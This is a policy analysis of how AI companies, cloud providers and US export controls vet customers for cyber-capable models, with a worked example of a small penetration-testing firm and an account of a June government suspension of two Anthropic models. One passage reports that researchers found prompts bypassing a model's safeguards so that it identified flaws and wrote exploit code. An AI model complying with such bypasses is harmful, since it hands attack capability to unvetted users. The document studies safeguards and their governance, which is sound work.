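Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give selected organizations early use of Claude Mythos Preview for defence. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the company feared the model would make large-scale AI-driven attacks more likely that year. Anthropic named Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. A flaw in their software could affect many people, so each partner that found and fixed one protected many systems besides its own.

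On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the project would add about 150 organizations, each of which had to meet the company's security requirements. This brought the total to roughly 200 (Tolomia, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, 2026). Before the expansion, Anthropic had worked for several weeks with existing partners, open-source maintainers and the US government. The government later took a larger part in choosing customers.

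Anthropic offered everyone else a more modest option, the Cyber Verification Program, which it introduced in April with the release of Claude Opus 4.7, according to Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*. Professionals could apply if the safeguards interfered with legitimate work. The program was free, had a single level of access, and covered only Opus and Sonnet models. In an approval email from September, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic tells a customer that it has adjusted the safeguards on the account to allow the uses described in the application.

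In August, some customers began using a stronger model through a product that didn't let them direct it freely. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* describes an upgrade to Claude Security, a code-scanning product for business customers. The upgraded product used Mythos 5 to find flaws, estimate their severity and recommend patches, which a qualified person had to approve before anyone changed the code. A scan like this may be more useful than a permissive model to a hospital without its own security researchers.

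Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reported that Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic believes the true number is at least five times higher, because the figure comes from a survey of only some partners. In October, however, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, and it began offering open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models.

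### The Cyber Verification Program since October

On 6 October, Anthropic merged the two schemes into a larger Cyber Verification Program with three tiers. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that vetted professionals need another route because the company's generally available models block most cyber work. All three tiers include Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, but Anthropic relaxes its cyber safeguards to a different degree in each. Safeguards in other areas, such as biology, stay in place. The conditions below come from the current guide, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

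| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, detecting attacks, confirming reported flaws | Authorized penetration testing and red-teaming, development of exploits and attack tools | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations whose testing teams do mainly offensive work | Organizations authorized to test systems such as power grids or interbank transfers |
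| Evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | Also proof of a testing record | Also proof of authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access blocks |
| Approved users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Review target | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None |

Red Team applicants must supply the most varied evidence. An established testing firm needs one item from a list that includes a recent credit for a CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of known security flaws) and an accreditation from a body such as CREST. A company with its own red team must document its wider security program, name the team's leader and show evidence of the team's skill. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

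Anthropic prefers evidence it can check at the source, such as an entry in a public registry. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough. This preference makes forgery harder, since an intruder would have to get into the registry as well as fake a certificate, but it also favours firms with a public record.

Anthropic and the US government jointly review each applicant for Specialized Access. Glasswing members moved into this tier without a new review for the current models. Anthropic expects most operators of critical infrastructure to use Defense Access, and running a power grid or a hospital does not by itself qualify an organization for Specialized Access.

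**Security conditions.** All applicants must protect their accounts with multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and replace API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December, Defense Access requires phishing-resistant authentication and no longer allows long-lived keys. Red Team organizations also need company email accounts, devices that they control, background checks on staff and limits on outgoing network traffic. Specialized Access adds single sign-on, which gives staff one managed login for all services, and managed devices with malware protection.

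Applicants attest to these controls themselves. Anthropic can enforce a few of them directly, because a workspace in its developer console stays inactive until its settings meet the requirements. In the console, organizations in the higher tiers must turn off API keys entirely, although the application requires them only to replace the keys every week. If an organization exceeds its seat limit, all its workspaces immediately lose their special access until it is back under the limit. Every administrator takes up a seat, even one who does no testing.

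**Data retention.** By default, Anthropic keeps customers' data so it can monitor for misuse. An organization that already has an exemption for Fable or Mythos models can use the program with zero data retention for internal work. Anthropic also plans a system that would let eligible organizations store the data in cloud infrastructure they control. The retention rule has kept out most customers of Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that resells Claude, because Bedrock does not yet support human review of safety flags.

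**Work for clients.** Approval covers only an organization's own code, products and systems, plus independent bug hunting within the program's rules. A firm that wants to serve clients must apply again for each service. In what Anthropic calls a managed service, the firm's staff run the model, review its work and give the client only the finished result. Since October, Anthropic has also accepted applications for defensive products whose users can neither direct the model nor see its raw output. It does not yet approve products that let clients prompt the model. Serving clients without approval is grounds for removal from the program. Without this rule, one vetted firm could pass its access on to hundreds of unvetted ones.

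No tier permits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion or election interference. Anthropic also forbids any request with stated malicious intent, but this rule doesn't stop people who hide their intent.

Anthropic may turn away applicants with flawless paperwork for reasons that have little to do with their conduct. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, from October, lists an organization's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over its access. It also says Anthropic will be more cautious with firms that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police.

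### The two programs side by side

| | OpenAI: Daybreak | Anthropic: Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Open to individuals | Blue | Defense Access |
| Models at the lowest tier | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet, with safeguards relaxed for defensive work |
| Evidence | Broad categories of information; no list of accepted documents | Detailed lists for each kind of Red Team applicant |
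| Account security | A physical security key for individuals; separate rules for organizations | Multi-factor authentication and short-lived credentials, with more controls at higher tiers |
| Seat limits | None stated; administrators choose the users | 75 for Red Team, 25 for Specialized |
| Zero data retention | Not included; customers arrange it separately | Only with an exemption |
| Service to clients | Through a separate partner program | Separate approval for each service |
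| Review target | None stated | From two days to two weeks; none for Specialized |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's programs differ most at the lowest tier. Anthropic lets an individual with a verified passport and a plausible description of their work use a Mythos model, and relies on the remaining safeguards to limit that person to defensive work. OpenAI reduces refusals on its strongest models only for Red organizations. Anthropic's approach helps more small defenders, but it depends on classifiers correctly distinguishing defensive requests from offensive ones.

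OpenAI's published criteria are vaguer than its April announcement led customers to expect. The company weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion measures how much good an applicant could do rather than whether it is honest. Applicants can't easily predict whether OpenAI will approve them, whereas a firm can check Anthropic's lists beforehand to see which documents it lacks.

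Google and Nvidia take part in these programs as launch partners in Glasswing. Google also sells Claude through its cloud, where customers in the Cyber Verification Program must agree to share data with Anthropic. On restricting access to their own models, Nvidia's safety framework has a line on customer screening and Google DeepMind researchers have made a suggestion about safety monitors, but both fall far short of a program with tiers and an application form.

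### A four-person firm applies

Suppose the hospital's penetration tester runs a four-person firm that she registered two years ago. Two of the four hold recognized certificates in offensive security, but the firm has no accreditation and has never been credited with finding a published vulnerability. The hospital wants to know whether an intruder could reach its patient records, so she needs a model that will write exploits and try them on a live network.

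At Anthropic, the Team plan limits a firm to Defense Access, so she opens a developer console account with her company email address and sets up billing. She then completes the identity and business checks in the application portal.

She has no accreditation, so she uses the route for smaller testing firms. It requires a business registration at least a year old, public information about the firm's services, two certified testers, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past year. She has all of these. If she had founded the firm six months ago, she would have to wait or obtain one of the credentials on the other list. The security conditions may take more work, since all four people must use devices under the firm's control and undergo background checks.

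Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days, and she can use that tier while her Red Team application is pending. It covers analysing malware and confirming flaws, but not the penetration test. If Anthropic rejects the Red Team application, she can apply again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence.

Red Team approval lets her test only her firm's own systems, and a four-person firm has few. Before she can start on the hospital, she has to register penetration testing as a managed service, describe how it works, and name a security contact and a responsible officer. She may fill both roles herself. That review takes about another week. If Anthropic meets both targets, she can begin after about three weeks, provided that the hospital sees only her finished report, not the model's raw output.

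She can start sooner with OpenAI by applying as an individual. She needs a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, and must stop signing in with a password. She may then get Blue, though OpenAI does not guarantee approval. Judging by the August test, Blue would help her very little with chains of exploits. She therefore needs Red for the hospital job, but OpenAI currently grants it only to organizations.

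She therefore submits a second request in the firm's name, describing its skills and the work it plans to do. According to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026), OpenAI requires Red organizations to use single sign-on and enforce multi-factor authentication through it, so the four-person firm may have to set up a login system it would not otherwise need. If she also wants GPT-6 Cyber, she must get another approval and pay $20 per million tokens she sends and $100 per million she receives.

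OpenAI's rules are less clear than Anthropic's about whether she may then test the hospital. Its guide allows customers to test systems they do not own if they have explicit authorization, and Red is meant for penetration testing. But the same guide limits Daybreak to internal use and bans it from "customer-facing workflows". OpenAI has a partner program for managed services and customer engagements. A careful tester would ask OpenAI in writing before using Red on a client's network, or apply to become a partner.

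Under their published requirements, neither company asks to see the hospital's contract for this test. OpenAI makes her responsible for staying within her authorization. Anthropic asks small firms for evidence of recent work, but she could meet that requirement with a report she wrote for a different client last spring.

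## What have cloud providers' abuse policies and customer checks shown?

Cloud providers had to decide how far to trust unknown customers long before AI companies did. They rent out servers, storage and networks, which customers can use to store a hospital's records or to attack the hospital. Most providers check little at sign-up and rely on catching abuse afterwards. In January 2024, the US government proposed requiring providers to verify their foreign customers, but the rule has not become law.

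### From sign-up to suspension

A new cloud customer usually needs only an email address and a means of payment, according to what companies told the US Commerce Department in 2021 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, 2024). Customers also agree to an acceptable-use policy, which lists prohibited uses. Large providers set quotas on new accounts, such as limits on virtual machines or specialized chips, and raise them on request. Quotas limit the provider's loss if a customer pays with a stolen card, and they slow down anyone who wants a thousand servers for an attack.

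After sign-up, providers watch for abuse. Google Cloud's five examples are malware, phishing, cryptocurrency mining, and two kinds of compromised credentials. If someone steals an honest customer's credentials, a passport check at sign-up would have found nothing wrong. Providers also hear from victims, who can look up whom to contact because an attack from a rented server comes from an internet address registered to the cloud provider.

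Google normally emails the project's owner about a violation and asks them to fix it. If the owner doesn't respond in time, Google may suspend the project, and in a security emergency it may do so without warning. Suspension shuts down whatever the project is running and locks its users out, according to Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*. After nine months, Google marks the project for deletion. The owner can appeal by explaining what the project does and how they have fixed the problem. Google aims to answer "in most cases" within two business days, though an earlier version of its guidance gave the two-day target without exceptions.

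Providers sometimes suspend honest customers. Harrison (2019), in *Project repeatedly suspended*, describes a hobby project that ran long computations on Google's servers. Google suspended it four times, apparently on suspicion of cryptocurrency mining. Each time, Harrison appealed and Google restored the account two days later, but the next suspension followed about a week after that. Mining and long calculations both keep processors busy for days, so the usage pattern alone can't distinguish them. The reviewers seem to have accepted Harrison's explanation, but it apparently had no effect on the detection system.

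A suspension can also deprive customers of the evidence they need for an appeal. Tanveer116004 (2026) reported that Google had suspended a company's live service as "hijacked". The team believed this was a false alarm but was locked out of the console, so it could not read its logs or replace its keys. In *Suspended for allegedly sending queries to websites to artificially increase traffic*, another customer, alpha_Algo, blamed a suspension on code that requested a price from a broker every ten seconds. These are the customers' own versions of events, and a few complaints cannot show how often Google is wrong.

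### Penetration tests at AWS

An authorized penetration test looks much like a real attack on the network, so cloud providers face nearly the same dual-use problem as the makers of coding agents. Amazon Web Services (AWS) used to handle it by reviewing each test. Customers had to request approval and wait for it before scanning their own systems, according to Auth0's *AWS Increases Security Scan Freedom*.

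AWS had dropped this requirement for eight services by 8 March 2019. An archived copy of AWS's *Penetration Testing* from that day allows customers to test their own infrastructure on those services without prior approval. Auth0, which provides login systems, used the change to scan more of what it exposed to the internet.

Standing rules took the place of the reviews. Customers may test what they run on AWS, but not AWS's own infrastructure, and they must report any flaw they come across in an AWS service. If someone complains about a test, AWS forwards the complaint to the tester, according to the March 2022 version of AWS's *Penetration Testing*. AWS has stricter rules for tests that could do more damage:

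- **Simulated denial-of-service attacks**, which flood a system with traffic, are open to a list of authorized partner firms. The firms don't need approval for each test, but they have to request an exception if they want to exceed the technical limits set out in AWS's *DDoS Simulation Testing*.
- **Some services are closed to testing.** AWS's *Load and penetration testing* rules out any customer tests of Connect Customer, because of the "inherent risk of damage".

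AWS looks mainly at the activity and vets the tester only for some of the riskiest work. OpenAI and Anthropic start with the applicant's identity at every tier of their trusted-access programs. AWS has kept its policy for more than seven years, which suggests that ending the reviews caused no serious trouble, though AWS may instead have found them too expensive to bring back.

AWS could give up the reviews partly because it hosts the target and can check which customer's account the target belongs to. A coding agent, however, can attack systems anywhere on the internet, and the model provider has no record of who owns them.

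A model provider could get some of this knowledge by asking customers to prove they control the systems they want tested. Website owners already prove they control a domain by putting a code in its settings. The hospital from the earlier example could put a code from the provider on those systems, and the provider could confine the agent to them. An intruder who still needed an exploit to get in couldn't plant the code. The method would not help with work that has no live target, such as writing an exploit for a published flaw in a software library.

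### The attempt to make identification mandatory

On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud infrastructure providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. Foreign hackers were renting American servers, attacking from them and moving to new ones before investigators could get the records. Foreign resellers made this easier, since they might not record who their customers were. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 extended the plan to resellers and to the training of large AI models. The Department published its proposed rule on 29 January 2024.

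| Subject | What the proposed rule would require |
|---|---|
| Who | Providers check whether each customer is a US person. They verify foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, meaning people who substantially control a customer or own at least 25% of it |
| Information | Name, address, means and source of payment, email address, telephone number, and the internet addresses from which the customer uses the account |
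| Records | This information, the evidence behind the verification, and how the provider resolved any discrepancy, for at least two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it |
| Foreign resellers | The same checks. A provider must drop a reseller within 30 days if it knows that the reseller has not fixed its failures |
| Oversight | A yearly certification to the Department, including how often the provider could not verify a customer |

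Each provider could choose how to verify customers' identities, with or without documents, as long as it could form a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. The Department left out national identification numbers because it thought checking them would be too burdensome. OpenAI's passport and selfie check therefore goes further than the rule would have required.

**Training reports.** Providers would have to report within 15 days if they knew or had reason to believe that a foreign customer was training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The report would name the customer and give the expected training dates and amount of computation. It would also describe how the customer protected the trained model, and any theft or other serious security incident in the past four years. The Department planned to specify later which models counted. The duty would not cover running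 a finished model, so an attacker could rent servers to run a downloaded one without triggering a report.

The Secretary of Commerce could exempt a provider from the identity checks, though not the training reports, by approving its program for deterring abuse. The program would have to define warning signs, such as unusual activity or a complaint from a victim, and set out how to detect and respond to them. Cooperating with investigators and belonging to a group that shares data on abuse would count in the provider's favour. Accepting good monitoring in place of a verified name fits awkwardly with the order's purpose, because monitoring can stop an attack but may leave investigators with no one to pursue.

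The rule would probably not cover a plain model API. It applies to services on which customers can run software they choose, but an API customer only sends requests to the provider's model. A coding agent that runs a customer's code on the provider's servers comes closer to meeting the definition.

### Objections and the rule's fate

The Department had received 21 comments on an earlier notice from September 2021. Commenters generally supported identity checks, but some predicted that any rule would fail because skilled attackers know how to evade the checks. Most wanted the Department to weigh the cost to providers against the benefit to national security. Many wanted an exemption for providers that follow best practices, while others argued that exemptions would defeat the rule's purpose. The executive order also allowed the Department to block accounts from particular countries or people,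 and some commenters warned that this would drive customers to foreign providers.

The 2024 proposal drew criticism for its breadth. In *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, Slack, Duffy and colleagues noted that its "expansive" definition covered content delivery networks, proxy services and domain name resolution. These services help move internet traffic, but most people wouldn't think of using them as renting a server. The lawyers compared the checks to those in finance and called them potentially burdensome.

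The Department estimated costs of about $271,000 to $172 million a year. It assumed that each new account would take 20 minutes of a manager's time, or about $39, and that each firm would open between 100 and 1,000 such accounts a year. That range of accounts might fit a small reseller, but hardly the four companies that the Department said dominate the market. At $39 each, checking a million customers would cost one provider $39 million. The Department did not have the data to quantify the benefits.

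AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as proposed and not enacted in May 2026. The part on AI had also lost its legal basis when Trump revoked the Biden order it relied on in January 2025. A narrower measure took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that give "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China and certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A data centre therefore has to know who ultimately owns its customers, but the measure is an export control and does not require identity checks for customers in general.

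### KYC for large training runs

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed checking only customers who buy very large amounts of computing power. They suggested starting at the amount needed to train a model like GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. Cloud providers bill by the hour for each chip, so they can calculate a customer's total without looking at any code or data. Providers would track customers as they approached the threshold, with warnings at, say, 50% and 80%, and complete the checks before a customer crossed it.

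The checks would resemble a bank's. The provider would identify the company, its directors and its beneficial owners, and ask what the computing power was for. It would report high-risk customers to the government, such as those on US sanctions lists or those requesting far more computing power than any current model needs. Egan and Heim expected evasion because some bank customers had split their money into smaller amounts when US banks had to report transactions above $10,000.

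Egan and Heim designed the scheme for training models and explicitly excluded the use of finished ones. Several features that make the scheme practical for training are missing when a customer rents a coding agent.

Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost less than 0.04% of that training bill. An order-size threshold low enough to flag such a search would also flag many ordinary software teams.

Egan and Heim expected nearly all customers to fall either far below the threshold or well above it. Customers of coding agents probably don't divide so clearly, because an honest team can easily spend more than an intruder.

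Training a large model works best on thousands of closely connected chips, so splitting the job across several providers slows the training down. A search for software flaws is easy to divide, as Anthropic's own method showed, so an attacker could spread it over twenty accounts at several companies with little loss.

Few customers place orders worth tens of millions of dollars, so the scheme could include a close check of each one. Such orders also usually go through a sales team, which has to learn something about the buyer anyway. A model provider that checked every API customer as closely would face the costs that cloud providers objected to in 2021.

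Reserving close checks for the most dangerous customers still works if the customer's intended use triggers them. An application for a model that writes exploits is a better trigger than a large bill, and OpenAI and Anthropic already build their tiers this way. Egan and Heim also suggested that providers share information to catch customers who split orders between them. They mention private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the others. AI companies could use it to find customers banned by more than one of them, although US antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors.

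### What carries over to a model provider

A model provider can see far more than a cloud provider. The compute provider Egan and Heim describe sees only chip-hours and other general measures, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic can usually read the prompt, the answer and the agent's commands. Someone who could read Harrison's code would have known at once that it wasn't mining cryptocurrency. Monitoring by model providers should therefore produce fewer false alarms of that kind, at least for customers without zero data retention. It helps the hospital's tester less, because the provider still needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as a code on the hospital's systems.

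Complaints from victims are much less useful to a model provider than to a cloud provider. When a customer runs the agent on their own machine, the attack comes from that machine, and the victim cannot tell which model was behind it. The victim therefore complains to the cloud or network company. Unless that company passes the complaint on, the model provider may never learn that its monitoring missed the attack. Providers that run the agent on their own servers avoid this problem because the attack comes from their own internet addresses.

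Google's practice of warning customers before suspending them suits abuse that depends on a running server, such as phishing sites or cryptocurrency mining, because shutting down the server stops the abuse. Closing a coding agent account does not stop a customer from using an exploit they have already saved, so a model provider that emails a warning and waits for a reply may act too late. Model providers therefore have good reason to check customers more thoroughly before giving them exploit tools than cloud providers do before renting them servers. Most coding agent users never need those tools, and for them the cloud providers' combination of easy sign-up, monitoring and appeals seems adequate.

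Model providers can also avoid some of the mistakes in the Google cases. They can block a suspended customer's new requests but still let the customer read the account's logs, which would provide evidence for an appeal. When a reviewer clears someone, the detection system should factor in that decision if the same pattern recurs. Otherwise, a penetration tester whose work triggers alarms every week could win every appeal and still be locked out for much of her contract with the hospital.

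## Can export-control screening be applied to a hosted model?

US export controls already require companies to ask who a customer is, where it is, who owns it and what it plans to do. OpenAI and Anthropic ask applicants many of the same questions. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use goods, software and technology. The regulations suit things that cross a border, but a hosted model stays on its developer's servers and the customer receives only its output. In June 2026, the Commerce Department nevertheless applied the regulations to two of Anthropic's hosted models, and Anthropic shut both off for all customers worldwide.

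### How an exporter screens a sale

Suppose a US company wants to sell a Brazilian hospital a program that launches and controls simulated attacks on the hospital's network. The company has to complete several checks before it sends anything.

1. **Classify the item.** The Commerce Control List gives each kind of controlled item a code and the reasons for controlling it. Software for directing attack code has its own entry. Most ordinary products have none, and need a licence only for certain destinations, users or uses.
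2. **Check the destination.** A chart shows which reasons for control apply to which countries. For this software, a sale to Brazil needs a licence unless an exception applies, while a sale to Canada does not.
3. **Check the end user.** The company searches for the hospital on restricted-party lists. These name people and organizations that may not receive US items, or may receive them only under a licence. BIS's Entity List is one of them.
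4. **Check the end use.** Even an unlisted item may need a licence if the exporter knows it will help build weapons of mass destruction or serve certain countries' military intelligence.
5. **Look for warning signs.** BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance describes red flags, such as a buyer who will not say what the product is for. An exporter who notices one must ask more questions, and cannot escape responsibility by choosing not to look.
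6. **Obtain a licence where one is needed.** The exporter applies to BIS, unless a standing exception covers the sale.

A listed company can try to get round the third check by buying through a subsidiary. In September 2025, BIS extended the Entity List's licence requirements to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies. It then suspended the change for a year as part of a trade deal with China, as International Trade Insights (2025) reported. Under the Federal Register notice (2025), the rule is due to return on 10 November 2026. Anthropic's ownership rule is broader in one respect, since it excludes subsidiaries based on where the parent has its headquarters, whether or not the parent is on a list.

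If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States, the law also treats this as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the rule does not apply to US citizens or lawful permanent residents. The rule covers source code but not finished programs. A Brazilian engineer in the company's Boston office could therefore run the attack software freely, but the company might need a licence before letting her read its source code.

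R Street, a think tank, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, because inspectors rely on serial numbers and site visits to confirm where an item ended up. A hosted model has neither, but all access to it runs through the provider's servers, which are a stronger chokepoint than hardware exporters have. By contrast, the Brazilian hospital could resell the attack program the day after it arrived, and the seller might never know.

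### What happened with intrusion software

Governments have tried to control attack tools without stopping security work, and their first attempt went badly. In December 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate export controls, added "intrusion software" to its control lists. The members were mainly concerned about companies selling spyware to repressive governments. They defined the term, roughly, as software that evades a device's monitoring or defeats its protections to take or change data, or to run outside instructions.

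Most exploits fit that description. The members controlled the products that create, deliver or operate intrusion software and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. The control on technology caused most of the trouble, because a detailed account of how an exploit works can count as technology for developing one.

BIS proposed a US version in May 2015 that would have required licences for exports to every country except Canada. Security researchers objected that anyone who reported a flaw to a foreign software maker would be exporting this kind of technology. Google expected to need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands, to cover its emails, bug reports and conversations among staff in different countries. A team responding to a live attack could not wait weeks for permission to share what it had found. Later that year, HP pulled out of a hacking contest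 in Tokyo because handling exploits was legally difficult under Japan's version of the controls.

BIS shelved its proposal after receiving more than 250 comments, and the US sought to renegotiate the controls with the other members. In December 2017, the members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an incident. They also narrowed the controls on products that operate intrusion software to cover only products used for its "command and control".

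The US rule took effect in March 2022, with an exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports that allows sales to most countries without a licence. The exception generally excludes embargoed countries, government buyers in a longer list of countries, and private buyers in places such as China and Russia, though banks and hospitals there can qualify. It doesn't apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a system without the system owner's authorization. The sale to the Brazilian hospital would qualify.

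Microsoft objected that researchers often cannot tell whether a foreign collaborator is working for a government. BIS kept the restriction anyway.

The exception depends on authorization, which also separates a penetration tester from an intruder. But exporters do not have to obtain proof of authorization, so the rule mainly catches those who ignore obvious signs. If the "reason to know" standard applied to model providers, a provider that reads its customers' prompts would have more reason to know about abuse, and therefore more legal exposure, than one that offers zero data retention. This would give providers an incentive to see less of what their customers do, which BIS's warning against looking away reduces but may not remove.

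### The control on model weights

In January 2025, BIS added a control on the weights, or trained parameters, of the most advanced AI models. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) describes a worldwide licence requirement for models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. Companies headquartered in the US or 18 allied countries and territories could send weights to most of the world without a licence if the recipient stored them in a facility that met security standards. By default, BIS would deny licences for China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes.

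The control covered only closed weights. Anyone could still publish a model's weights, and BIS also exempted closed models less powerful than the best published one. Closed models would thus drop out of the control as open-weight models overtook them. This exemption makes sense if the aim is to protect a lead, since guarding weights weaker than those already free to download achieves little, but it does nothing about a dangerous ability that has already spread.

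BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* added a red flag to the agency's customer guidance, warning providers of computing services about helping to train a controlled model for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in certain places.

Companies never had to comply with the rule because BIS announced in May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, that it would not enforce it. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the rule was still legally in effect because BIS had not completed the steps to rescind it (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). The rule on remote access to chips, which took effect on 19 November 2026, removed the entry for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster.

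Even full enforcement would have barely affected a coding agent's customers, because they never receive the weights. It would have affected developers that moved a model to a foreign data centre or whose foreign staff could open the weight files.

### Nineteen days in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Amazon researchers then found prompts that got past some of Fable 5's safeguards and led it to identify software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government learned of the researchers' report.

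At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Under the letter, Anthropic needed a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, and could face criminal and civil penalties if it didn't comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026).

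Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available. The EU had secured an offer of access to Mythos only days earlier, after weeks of negotiation, and then lost it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

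On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported. He cited "significant progress" in the talks. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the department had weighed "diversion risks", the usual export-control term for the danger that an item ends up with someone other than the approved user. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the requirements if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

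On 30 June, the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day. The Atlantic Council reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organizations for the time being.

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, though this caused more false alarms during routine coding and debugging.

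### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick's letter gave no specific reasons. Rozenshtein summarizes the fullest account from the government's side, given by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both parties had shown that users could get past Fable 5's guardrails, and that the administration acted only after Anthropic refused its request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He described the result of the bypass as the "operability of a cyber weapon".

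Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow and the flaws were minor and already known. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the recall disproportionate and warned that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. Anthropic also said the government had given it only verbal evidence. It later tested the claim that other models could do the same. Weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

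The company that ran these tests had the most to gain, but anyone could check the other developers' models, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. The tests make it unlikely that the reported examples gave attackers anything new. They are less reassuring about what a more persistent attacker might have found, since researchers discovered this bypass within days of the release. Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock many harmful abilities at once.

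Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler attributed such assessments to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing body. This is in tension with Anthropic's report that CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true if the government thought that even strong safeguards were inadequate for this model, but it has not published an assessment that would show whether it did.

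According to Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, others claimed that the order was a response to Anthropic sharing a powerful model with a South Korean telecommunications company, or an extension of Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon over military use of Claude.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

The answer depends on what the government is controlling. Rozenshtein distinguishes three possibilities, each with a different weakness.

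| Controlled item | When an export would occur | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Someone sends them abroad or gives a foreign employee access to them | Ordinary users never receive them |
| Dangerous output | The model gives a foreign user controlled technical information | Most answers contain none |
| Access to the running model | A foreign person uses it at all | BIS has long treated remote use of software as no export |

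Lutnick's letter went furthest towards the last of these. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had concluded that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that industry had relied on these opinions, which were still on BIS's website. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. This suggests that many lawmakers thought BIS lacked the power, although Congress sometimes legislates to confirm a power that an agency may already have.

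According to Mayer Brown, the letter relied on two legal grounds. One was a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule that lets BIS inform a company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. BIS can send such an "is informed" letter privately, and it takes effect immediately.

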